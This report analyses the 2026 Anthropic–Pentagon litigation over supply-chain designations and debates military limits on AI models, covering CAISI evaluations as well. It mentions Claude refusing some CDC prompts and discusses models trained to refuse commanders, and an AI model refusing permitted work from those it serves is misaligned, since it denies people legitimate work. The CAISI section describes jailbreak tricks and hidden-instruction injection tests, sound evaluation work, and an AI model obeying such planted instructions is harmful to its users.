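Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no power to issue his order. Anthropic had mentioned several procurement statutes only in passing, and it had not shown that the president clearly exceeded whatever authority the Constitution gives him over the agencies. The order failed instead because of its motive and the lack of a hearing. A future president with a better reason and a fairer procedure could perhaps stop agencies from using a company's products.

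Lin ruled that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had broken the law by issuing final orders to drop Anthropic. Five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on that claim because they had taken only interim steps. Four more, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, had not acted on the order and won on every claim.

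Lin also left some of the free-speech arguments undecided. She did not need to rule on Anthropic's claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, which would be a broader wrong than retaliating for particular statements.

### The Washington court before its ruling

The Washington judges were more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner). But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

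This was a reasonable way to treat an emergency request during the war with Iran, though it understated how much Anthropic could lose. The company had estimated that all the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But Lin had already blocked most of them, so the harm from the section 4713 designation alone was probably much smaller.

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether judges could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach". *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026) reported that both sides faced hard questions about a statute that courts had rarely interpreted.

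The hearing also took up the "black box" problem in AI, according to *D.C. Circuit Review* on the legal blog Notice & Comment. Engineers cannot predict everything a model will do by inspecting the numbers inside it, so they have to test it, and they cannot test every situation. Michael had argued that with Claude the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

This argument helps the government because a customer that cannot fully inspect a product has to rely on the supplier's good faith. It also makes judges less willing to overrule the Pentagon on how much risk is tolerable. But the models of OpenAI, Google and xAI cannot be fully inspected either, so the government needs another reason for distrusting Anthropic in particular.

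Two days after the hearing, the judges asked for more briefs. On 4 June Anthropic told them it had received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider the designation. The judges joined Anthropic's second petition, No. 26-1162, which apparently challenged that decision, to the original case, No. 26-1049. They ordered another round of briefs, which Henderson thought unnecessary.

### Katsas's opinion

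On 25 September the court rejected both petitions. In an opinion joined by Rao, Katsas began from the position that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" when a decision involves "assessments of national security", as quoted by the trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic. He concluded that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

The main legal question was whether section 4713 covers a supplier that means no harm. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Katsas focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". He read the definition's verbs in their neutral senses and found no general requirement of bad motive or secrecy. To "deny" a function, for example, could simply mean "to decline to grant or allow" it.

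The choice of reading affects how much weight to give a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The agency was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners to fix the problem. Lin gave the incident little weight because nobody at the CDC seems to have suspected malice. On Katsas's reading, malice is irrelevant, and the incident matters because a limit built by the supplier kept the government from using a function it wanted.

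This also made the government's case much easier to prove. The government no longer had to show that Anthropic might sabotage a model, only that Anthropic might limit what the Pentagon could do with one, which Anthropic openly said it wanted to do. Katsas found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems created a risk covered by the statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

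The judge rejected the free-speech claim because he thought the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not from its public statements (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Anthropic may have made this easier by the way it presented its claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, its emergency motion in March described the designation as retaliation for refusing to remove Claude's limits. It is easier for a judge to call that refusal a business decision than to say the same of an essay or an interview.

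Anthropic's claim that it had been denied a hearing also failed, since Katsas held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution. Hegseth had used the statute's urgent procedure, and by September Anthropic had received its reconsideration, though from the same department that had already ruled against it.

The result still fits poorly with *Hesai*, in which the same appeals court had required a hearing first. On 19 August, the day after that decision, Anthropic sent the judges a newly issued ruling that was almost certainly *Hesai*. Congress did not intend the urgent procedure in section 4713 to take away companies' constitutional rights, so the outcome has to depend on whether there really was an emergency. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which suggests that it could have waited a few weeks for a reply.

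### Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and concluded that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what its restrictions were and had negotiated over them for months.

She also argued that, under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly intends to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product, because enforcing the restriction would count as manipulation.

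The wording of section 4713 gives some support to both sides. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, introducing an unwanted function, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But the list starts with sabotage and ends with "otherwise manipulate", and lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more acts of the same kind. Refusing to license a product for certain uses has little in common with sabotaging it.

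Henderson's reading seems better. It gives the list a common theme, and it explains why Congress let an agency exclude a supplier before hearing from it, a harsh procedure that suits a suspected spy much better than a supplier that holds out in negotiations. The statute's other conditions still formally limit the Pentagon, but they constrain it less if judges also defer to it on whether it has met them.

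### Do the rulings conflict?

The table sets Lin's August ruling beside the majority's opinion in September.

| Issue | San Francisco (Lin) | Washington (Katsas) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, not open contract terms | Section 4713 covers a supplier's limits on its product, whatever the supplier's motive |
| The government's motive | To punish public criticism | To respond to a refusal of contract terms |
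| Risk of sabotage | No specific reason to expect it; Anthropic cannot reach deployed models | Intent to sabotage not required; "ample support" for a covered risk |
| Deference | The government deserves it, but must give genuine reasons | The Pentagon deserves "more deference" on national security |
| Process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | Hegseth stayed within the statute and the Constitution |

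The two rulings on the definitions can both be right, because section 4713 is broader and Congress might have wanted it to cover suppliers that section 3252 does not.

The courts also considered different risks. Lin looked for a reason to fear that Anthropic would secretly sabotage Claude and found none. Katsas needed only to find that Anthropic's known limits could stop the military from using Claude as it wished, so the government could win on that point even if it lost on sabotage.

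The rulings conflict on motive. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day for largely the same reasons, and it is difficult to see how he could have been retaliating under one statute but not the other. One explanation is that Lin considered Trump's order, the boycott and the section 3252 designation together, as the government conceded she should. A ban on all commerce with a company looks much more like punishment than removing its product from military computers does. Anthropic told the Washington court that Hegseth's post of 27 February was part of the section 4713 decision, but the boycott was not before that court.

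Officials may also have had mixed motives. Hegseth was plainly angry about both the refusal and the publicity. The legal question is then whether he would have acted without the publicity, and Lin made the government prove that he would have. The officials' language and the timing fit her account better, but the ultimatum fits Katsas's better, because Hegseth threatened the designation over a contract term and carried out the threat when Anthropic rejected the term.

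Both judges had to apply the Fifth Amendment's due process requirement, but they disagreed about urgency. Lin's ruling is more persuasive on this point because she explained why the government's remaining concern, a flaw in some future model, was not urgent. Neither ruling binds the other court. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agreed with Lin, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to settle the constitutional questions.

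### What remains in force

The section 4713 exclusion has been in force since March. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) noted that the appeals court delayed the effect of its decision, but the delay does not help Anthropic because the court had never suspended the exclusion.

Lin's ruling blocks the section 3252 designation, the boycott, and the agencies' enforcement of Trump's order. The Treasury can therefore buy Claude again, and a defence contractor can use Claude in its private business. Anthropic gained much less within the Pentagon, because the section 4713 exclusion still applies there.

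The government's appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned only the March injunction. Both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled, which it now has. But Lin has since replaced that injunction with a permanent one, so the government would normally need a new appeal to overturn her final judgment. It is unclear whether the government has filed one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier thinks the petition has a good textual argument, because the majority relied on a dictionary for words whose purpose Congress had made clear elsewhere. The apparent tension with *Hesai* may also help, since appeals courts use rehearings partly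 to keep their decisions consistent.

The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably take it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to overrule such panels, but they are weaker evidence that it will do so here, because full-court rehearings are rare and the judges turn down most requests for them.

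## Should a developer be able to limit how the military uses its model?

A developer should be free to turn down military work or attach conditions to it, and the military should be free to buy from someone else if it dislikes the conditions. Most people on both sides of the Anthropic dispute roughly accept this. They disagree about companies whose products the armed forces already depend on, and about what the government may do to a company that refuses.

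### Refusing, switching suppliers and punishing

Anthropic never claimed a right to the Pentagon's business. When Amodei rejected the ultimatum in February, he wrote that it was the Pentagon's prerogative "to select contractors most aligned with their vision", Fortune reported. Anthropic later told the federal appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Former judges appointed by both parties wrote in a supporting brief that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to the television station KVIA.

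A group of former senior national security officials, in a brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, accepted that the government could drop Anthropic if it preferred a different product. But they argued that the First Amendment bars the government from punishing the company for "conscientious beliefs" about dangerous uses of Claude. They also cited the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. That argument was weak, because courts normally apply the ban to acts of a legislature, and Congress had not punished anyone.

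Twenty-two former senior military officials, including past secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, also asked a court to block the designation, Newsday (2026) reported. They appealed to the rule of law in the armed forces, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*. Their support carries some weight because one might expect former commanders to resent a supplier's conditions more than most people. It is weaker evidence that the conditions were wise, since an officer could think Anthropic's restrictions were a nuisance and still object to treating the company like a foreign agent. In a separate letter, former CIA director Michael Hayden and others argued that these designations exist to keep out companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce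 Pentagon's Tactics*.

A company can support the military's access to technology and still oppose the punishment of Anthropic, as Microsoft has. In 2019, when employees objected to a contract to supply the Army with headsets, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. In 2026, Microsoft joined the retired military leaders in asking the court to block Anthropic's designation.

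The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, wanted Anthropic to win without weakening the Pentagon. Its allies included Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang and Roland, 2026) summarises the group's argument that Congress gave the Pentagon substantial power over supply-chain risks, but preferred reducing a risk to banning a supplier and did not let agencies infer a risk from foreign ownership alone. The group particularly emphasised the duty to consider less intrusive measures first.

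This is a good principle as well as a legal requirement. If the Pentagon objected to the conditions on Claude's use, it could have bought a model without them. It would need another reason to penalize the developer beyond that.

Leigh Ann O'Neill, chief legal affairs officer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026) that a company can become "materially intertwined with national-security operations". O'Neill says the government may then treat the company's conditions, and the uncertainty they create, as serious supply-chain concerns. This is a decent argument for removing Claude from military systems, including those that contractors build, but it does not explain why a contractor should also have to stop using Claude for non-military work, such as answering boat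 owners' questions.

Punishment could also drive away Pentagon suppliers. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warns that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a finding of supply-chain risk, technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the trouble. The eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May were evidently not deterred, but a smaller company that could not afford a year of litigation might be.

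### The government's case

The case for the Pentagon begins with accountability for the use of force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war or summon the defence secretary to explain it. Neither has comparable power over Amodei. O'Neill argues that decisions about war must therefore stay with "constitutionally accountable officials".

The political scientist Peter Feaver has argued that civilian leaders in a democracy have a "right to be wrong", so an officer may advise against a foolish policy but must not block it. Hegseth and Michael applied much the same rule to a supplier. But unlike an officer, who takes an oath and serves under orders, a company has only signed a contract and can decline to sign another.

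Accountability also requires people to know what officials are doing. The military uses these models on classified networks, and Senator Warren complained in July that even Congress had learned almost nothing about the contracts. The Pentagon's defenders can fairly reply that secrecy calls for stronger oversight by Congress and the courts, and that Anthropic's decisions about who gets an exception are hardly more open. That reply supports leaving decisions about force to officials, but it does not show that any particular company has to supply the models.

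Hegseth and Michael both called Anthropic's restrictions a veto. The word suggests that Amodei could have stopped an operation, but the restrictions only ruled out using one product for two kinds of work. Accountable Pentagon officials had also agreed to work under Anthropic's terms in 2025, and governments limit their own freedom whenever they sign a contract.

The government's best answer is that Claude was the only frontier model on its classified systems. If a job needed such a model, Anthropic's refusal might have prevented it, at least until a replacement was ready. A supplier's power therefore depends on how easily the customer can replace it. It also depends on whether the supplier can enforce its terms, which Anthropic could hardly do after delivering Claude.

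Suppliers restrict the military more often than the argument about vetoes implies. Manufacturers of military equipment often withhold the technical data needed to repair it, so troops have to wait for a contractor. These limits exist mainly to protect revenue, which makes them harder to defend than Anthropic's. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed general rules for all contractors that would let troops repair their own equipment in urgent conditions and make contractors justify restrictions on technical data.

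Officials also argue that commanders need tools that will not refuse in an emergency, a point that Michael's hypothetical missile attack illustrates well. This argument is much stronger against refusals that a developer trains into the model, or a service that the supplier can switch off, than against contract terms, which cannot themselves stop the model from responding. If Claude would have complied, an officer who broke the contract to stop a missile would have faced, at worst, a dispute with Anthropic afterwards.

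A model that never refuses is also dangerous, because it might act on a mistaken order or on one from an enemy who has stolen an officer's password. The Pentagon could reply that a commander on the spot can weigh such risks better than an engineer who trained the model months earlier, and in most emergencies that is probably true. The two sides could have prepared for many of these emergencies by listing the situations in which the restrictions would lapse and requiring a report afterwards. If Anthropic offered to take a phone call instead, as Michael says, that offer was a poor substitute.

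Finally, the Pentagon argues that the law already forbids the abuses Anthropic feared. But officials decide first, and often in secret, what the law allows. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret surveillance court. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme, a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised it.

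Congress voted within weeks to end the bulk collection, so defenders of the system can say that it corrected itself, although the correction took nine years and required an illegal leak. A company can sometimes see a legal problem that government lawyers have dismissed. The phone company Qwest reportedly refused the agency's requests for call records after the September 2001 attacks because it doubted that they were legal.

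### The developers' case

Companies normally decide what to sell and on what terms, even when the customer's plans are lawful. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted the sale of several of its medicines to keep them out of lethal injections, although many states allow executions. States that wanted to carry out executions had to find other drugs or methods. Anthropic's refusal was similar, except that the customer was the federal government and the product was much harder to replace.

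O'Neill thinks this difference is decisive. She says Anthropic wants to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". Her criticism has some merit, because Anthropic sought national security work, advertised its success and became hard to remove. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, boasted that Anthropic was the first frontier company on the government's classified networks.

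Governments make some essential businesses, such as railways and phone companies, serve all customers. But they usually do this through general laws, with rules on prices and safety, and Congress has passed no such law for AI models. O'Neill's argument supports at most a duty not to leave abruptly. A supplier that has made itself essential should give plenty of notice and help its customer move to another product, as Amodei promised to do.

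Developers have a stronger claim when they say they know where their models are unreliable, as Anthropic did when it refused to allow autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could object that a software company knows little about combat, and that soldiers have always used imperfect weapons when the alternatives were worse. A missile defence system that fails one time in ten might still be worth having.

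The objection shows that the military should judge what failure rate is acceptable. But the Pentagon cannot judge this well without knowing the actual failure rate, and the developer often has the best evidence of it. The reliability argument also supports a temporary ban rather than a permanent one. If Claude passed realistic tests for a particular weapon, the argument would mostly no longer apply to that weapon. If Anthropic still wanted the ban, it would have to say openly that it objected to the weapon itself.

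Its argument about surveillance is that the law has not caught up with how cheaply AI can search purchased records. This argument does not depend on the AI making errors. The obvious objection is that Congress should fill the gap by voting, rather than leaving a company to fill it according to its own values.

This objection looks stronger with the politics reversed. If the dominant AI supplier opposed gun control and barred federal agencies from using its model to trace firearms, many people who admire Anthropic's stand would be furious and would probably say that a company had no business overruling the law. Anthropic's supporters can consistently defend both companies' right to refuse, but they must then accept refusals they dislike. They can also say that a contract term is a stopgap that Congress could make unnecessary by passing a law.

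Finally, developers say that the government can buy elsewhere. This was only partly true in February, when no other frontier model was ready for classified work, but it became much more true after the May agreements. It might become false if all the leading developers adopted the same restrictions, as many of their employees wanted.

The availability of other suppliers also weakens the case for the restrictions themselves. If the Pentagon can easily get another model to profile Americans, Anthropic's ban does not protect them much. If it can't, the ban protects them, but Anthropic has much of the power that Hegseth complained about.

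A ban can still do some good between these extremes, though less than the phrase "red line" suggests. It may force an agency to use a worse model or to explain to Congress why it needs a different supplier. It also lets a company's staff avoid helping with something they consider wrong.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping Project Maven automatically identify objects in drone footage. The next spring, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". In June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a commitment it dropped in February 2025.

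Google and Anthropic both gave ethical reasons for turning down lawful military work, but Google wanted to leave, while Anthropic wanted to stay under its existing restrictions. Google's position was easier for the Pentagon to accept because a customer does not have to argue about what the terms mean with a supplier that leaves when its contract ends. The Pentagon also did not depend on Google the way it later depended on Claude.

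Officials were annoyed in 2018 too. General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained to senators in 2019 that Google's work in China indirectly helped the Chinese military. But the government did not declare Google a security risk, and in 2022 the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. This much milder response to a supplier's refusal seems to have worked.

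Maven also shows that a refusal may achieve little. The project continued with other contractors, and Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to find and choose targets. Google's employees kept their company out of this work for some years but did not stop the military from doing it.

### Apple and the FBI

The FBI's dispute with Apple was about whether the government could force a company to write software. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone. Investigators could not keep guessing the passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection. Apple refused, arguing that such a tool would endanger all its customers and that forcing its engineers to write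 code violated the First Amendment.

The FBI had a stronger legal case for its search than the Pentagon had for its demand ten years later. The FBI wanted to open one phone, a judge had approved the search, and the county that owned the phone had consented. The Pentagon wanted advance permission for every lawful use. But the FBI was asking for much more work. Apple would have had to create a product it thought dangerous, while Anthropic could have met the Pentagon's contractual demand by deleting two restrictions.

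Apple also was not the FBI's contractor in this matter, so the government could not threaten to take its business elsewhere. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's case is therefore Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. If the government had then demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude, Anthropic's objections would have closely resembled Apple's.

In March 2016 the government dropped the case because an outside company had found a way into the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not pursued every technical option before going to court. Officials had wrongly believed that only Apple could help, which is a reason to be careful when an agency says it has no alternative to a supplier.

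The two disputes also differ in when a court became involved. The FBI asked a judge for an order, which Apple could contest before having to comply. Hegseth announced Anthropic's penalty on social media, leaving the company to challenge it in court afterward. Donald Trump, then a candidate, called for a boycott of Apple in 2016, but he had no government power to enforce it.

### Starlink near Crimea

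An incident involving Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, offers the best support for the Pentagon's worries. In September 2022 Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive drone boats that relied on Starlink, but the boats lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the service had not been active there and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on.

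Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. He may have been sincere, and even right to worry, but he was a businessman making a judgement about nuclear escalation during someone else's war. A supplier refused a commercial service that a commander needed during an operation, which is very close to what Michael feared from Anthropic.

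Anthropic could not have done the same with Claude, because it had no way to switch the model on or off. OpenAI's cloud service is technically closer to Starlink. Other differences favour SpaceX. The customer near Crimea was a foreign military, and SpaceX had no Pentagon contract for that service in Ukraine at the time. Musk was also deciding whether to extend a service, and refusing to extend one is easier to defend than breaking a promise to provide it.

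The US government responded to the clearest recent case of a supplier limiting a military operation by buying more from that supplier on better terms. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available when it relied on them. That year the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine.

Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes continuing fears that companies supplying missile defence as a subscription could shut it off or restrict it for arbitrary reasons. The defence bill it examines treats missile defence as an "inherently governmental function", which only federal employees or the armed forces can perform. Such a rule addresses the danger directly by keeping the government in control of the systems it cannot do without, regardless of who built them.

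### Should Congress set the limits?

A law would answer several of the objections to both sides. Elected representatives would choose the limits, which would bind every supplier and agency, and an official could not remove them by rewriting a contract. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) took this view and urged Congress to use the defence bill, a natural place for such rules because Congress passes one every year. According to Lawfare, the 2026 act had already increased congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis.

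Members of Congress introduced several more ambitious bills in June 2026. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would set requirements for human judgement in autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed keeping AI out of nuclear targeting, and Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also offered bills. Another came from Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence policy and defence spending panels.

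Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted text that drew largely on the Coons-Reed bill and included substantial parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). This bipartisan agreement came a few months after the government had tried to expel Anthropic. But the same draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

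The committee kept the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added conditions that make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would log failures and near misses. The draft also forbade using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

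These rules are weaker than Anthropic's restriction in at least one respect. A commander who sends drones into a marked area and lets them choose their targets might satisfy the committee's text, as long as an officer could watch the drones and call them off. The draft's testing rules also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions. That office may lack the means to do so, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

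On surveillance, the draft would ban using the technology to "monitor, track, profile or target" people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). As summarized there, the ban seems broader than Anthropic's, which covered only mass surveillance. But the Arms Control Association considers the text less specific than the other Democratic proposals. A short, sweeping ban leaves a lot for government lawyers to interpret, which was also the original problem with "lawful".

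The House armed services committee instead wanted the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called this a "big change". The extended directive would cover systems that draw up target lists for a person to approve, which Anthropic's ban did not. But the Pentagon would write the details and could presumably loosen them later.

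Congress has been less willing to protect companies that refuse. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies for declining to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee 16 to 25, along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One speaker objected to "jamming" the matter into an amendment. The phrase "high-risk technology" would have needed a careful definition, because a company could use a loose one to get out of an ordinary contract.

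The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, which both chambers still had to vote on. The Senate limits described above come from the June draft, and negotiators may have changed or dropped them. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also promotes autonomy by setting standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships.

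If Congress banned the mass profiling of Americans, Anthropic would have much less need for its own ban. But a law that permits a weapon does not make Claude reliable enough to control it, and a developer that knows its model is likely to fail should still be able to refuse to sell it for that purpose.

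## How do civilian and intelligence agencies deal with the same developers?

Civilian and intelligence agencies mostly cooperate with AI developers, including Anthropic. While the Pentagon defended its designation of the company in 2026, the Commerce Department tested Anthropic's models and the White House set up a way to get early access to the models best at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has a leading role in the new testing, is part of the Pentagon, so the division was not simply between departments. Nearly all this cooperation is voluntary, and the government has kept much of it secret.

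### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, can examine unreleased American models only with their developers' consent. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). It also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the Commerce Department's new directives.

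In its published tests from summer 2026, CAISI used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a cloud connection, much as a business customer would, while the models stayed on someone else's servers. To test the models' abilities, CAISI used versions without the outer filters that screen the public's requests. These versions could still refuse a task because they kept their training to refuse. Testing without the filters is useful because when a filter blocks a task, testers can't see whether the model could have done it.

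The developer and the government see the results first, and the public sees some of them later. In 2024, the unit and its British counterpart published reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The unit's later public reports have mostly covered Chinese models.

CAISI cannot stop a release, so a bad evaluation result has no automatic consequence. The results may matter more when the government is the buyer. NIST describes an agreement under which CAISI will help GSA, the central purchasing agency, evaluate AI for GSA's USAi platform before agencies use it. A developer that did badly could lose federal customers but still sell to everyone else.

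### The test of a Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how a test works. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June with open weights, so CAISI could download the model and run it on its own servers. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two public tests. It then compared GLM-5.2 with several American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

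One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. It scores points at 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to making the software run any instructions the attacker chooses.

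The table gives scores in per cent on four of CAISI's tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

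CAISI combines such scores using item response theory, a method from the study of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)})$. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks and plotted ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model 400 points stronger has about a 91% chance.

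On this scale, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. These comparisons are useful, but a single number is adequate only if a better model is better at everything. Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.5 at attacking the browser but slightly behind it on the puzzles.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own software test, which no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6. The gap was much smaller on the public science questions. This may mean that GLM-5.2 had seen similar questions in training, but all four models score above 90% on them, which leaves little room for a gap.

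CAISI's May evaluation had similarly found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, did worse on some tests that its developer's report had left out. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make the model look bad.

CAISI also tested whether the models would help criminals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added tricks from the internet for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. For this part, CAISI tested the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as people who download it would get it. The comparison is fair for downloaded copies, but Z.ai's own online service might do better.

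Alongside its criticisms, the report included a favorable result for the Chinese model. CAISI tried to hijack the models by hiding instructions in simulated emails and documents, and none of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

### Why agencies wanted Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, saying its hacking abilities were too dangerous. CAISI's results mostly support that concern. ExploitBench gives the model the patch for each flaw. Criminals also have the patch once a software company publishes it, so a model that can turn a patch into an attack makes the period before customers install the fix much more dangerous.

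The same ability is useful to defenders. The Treasury, for example, could run such a model on its own software, find which flaws an attacker could actually exploit, and fix those first. An agency that refused to deal with Anthropic would have to do without the model or wait for a competitor to match it.

Agencies began talking to Anthropic in April about using Mythos, as the San Francisco court later noted. The court's March injunction helped, because it had just freed every agency outside the Pentagon to use the company's products. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the section 4713 exclusion presumably applied to its purchases too. But borrowing a model to test it may not count as a purchase, so the NSA could probably have examined Mythos while the rest of the Pentagon was removing Claude.

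### The order of 2 June

On 2 June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the order to Anthropic's decision about Mythos. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it, but the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out compulsory approval of this kind for AI models.

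The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director uses the testing process to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA and White House officials. Under the framework, developers can submit models for that decision and give the government early access to the covered ones.

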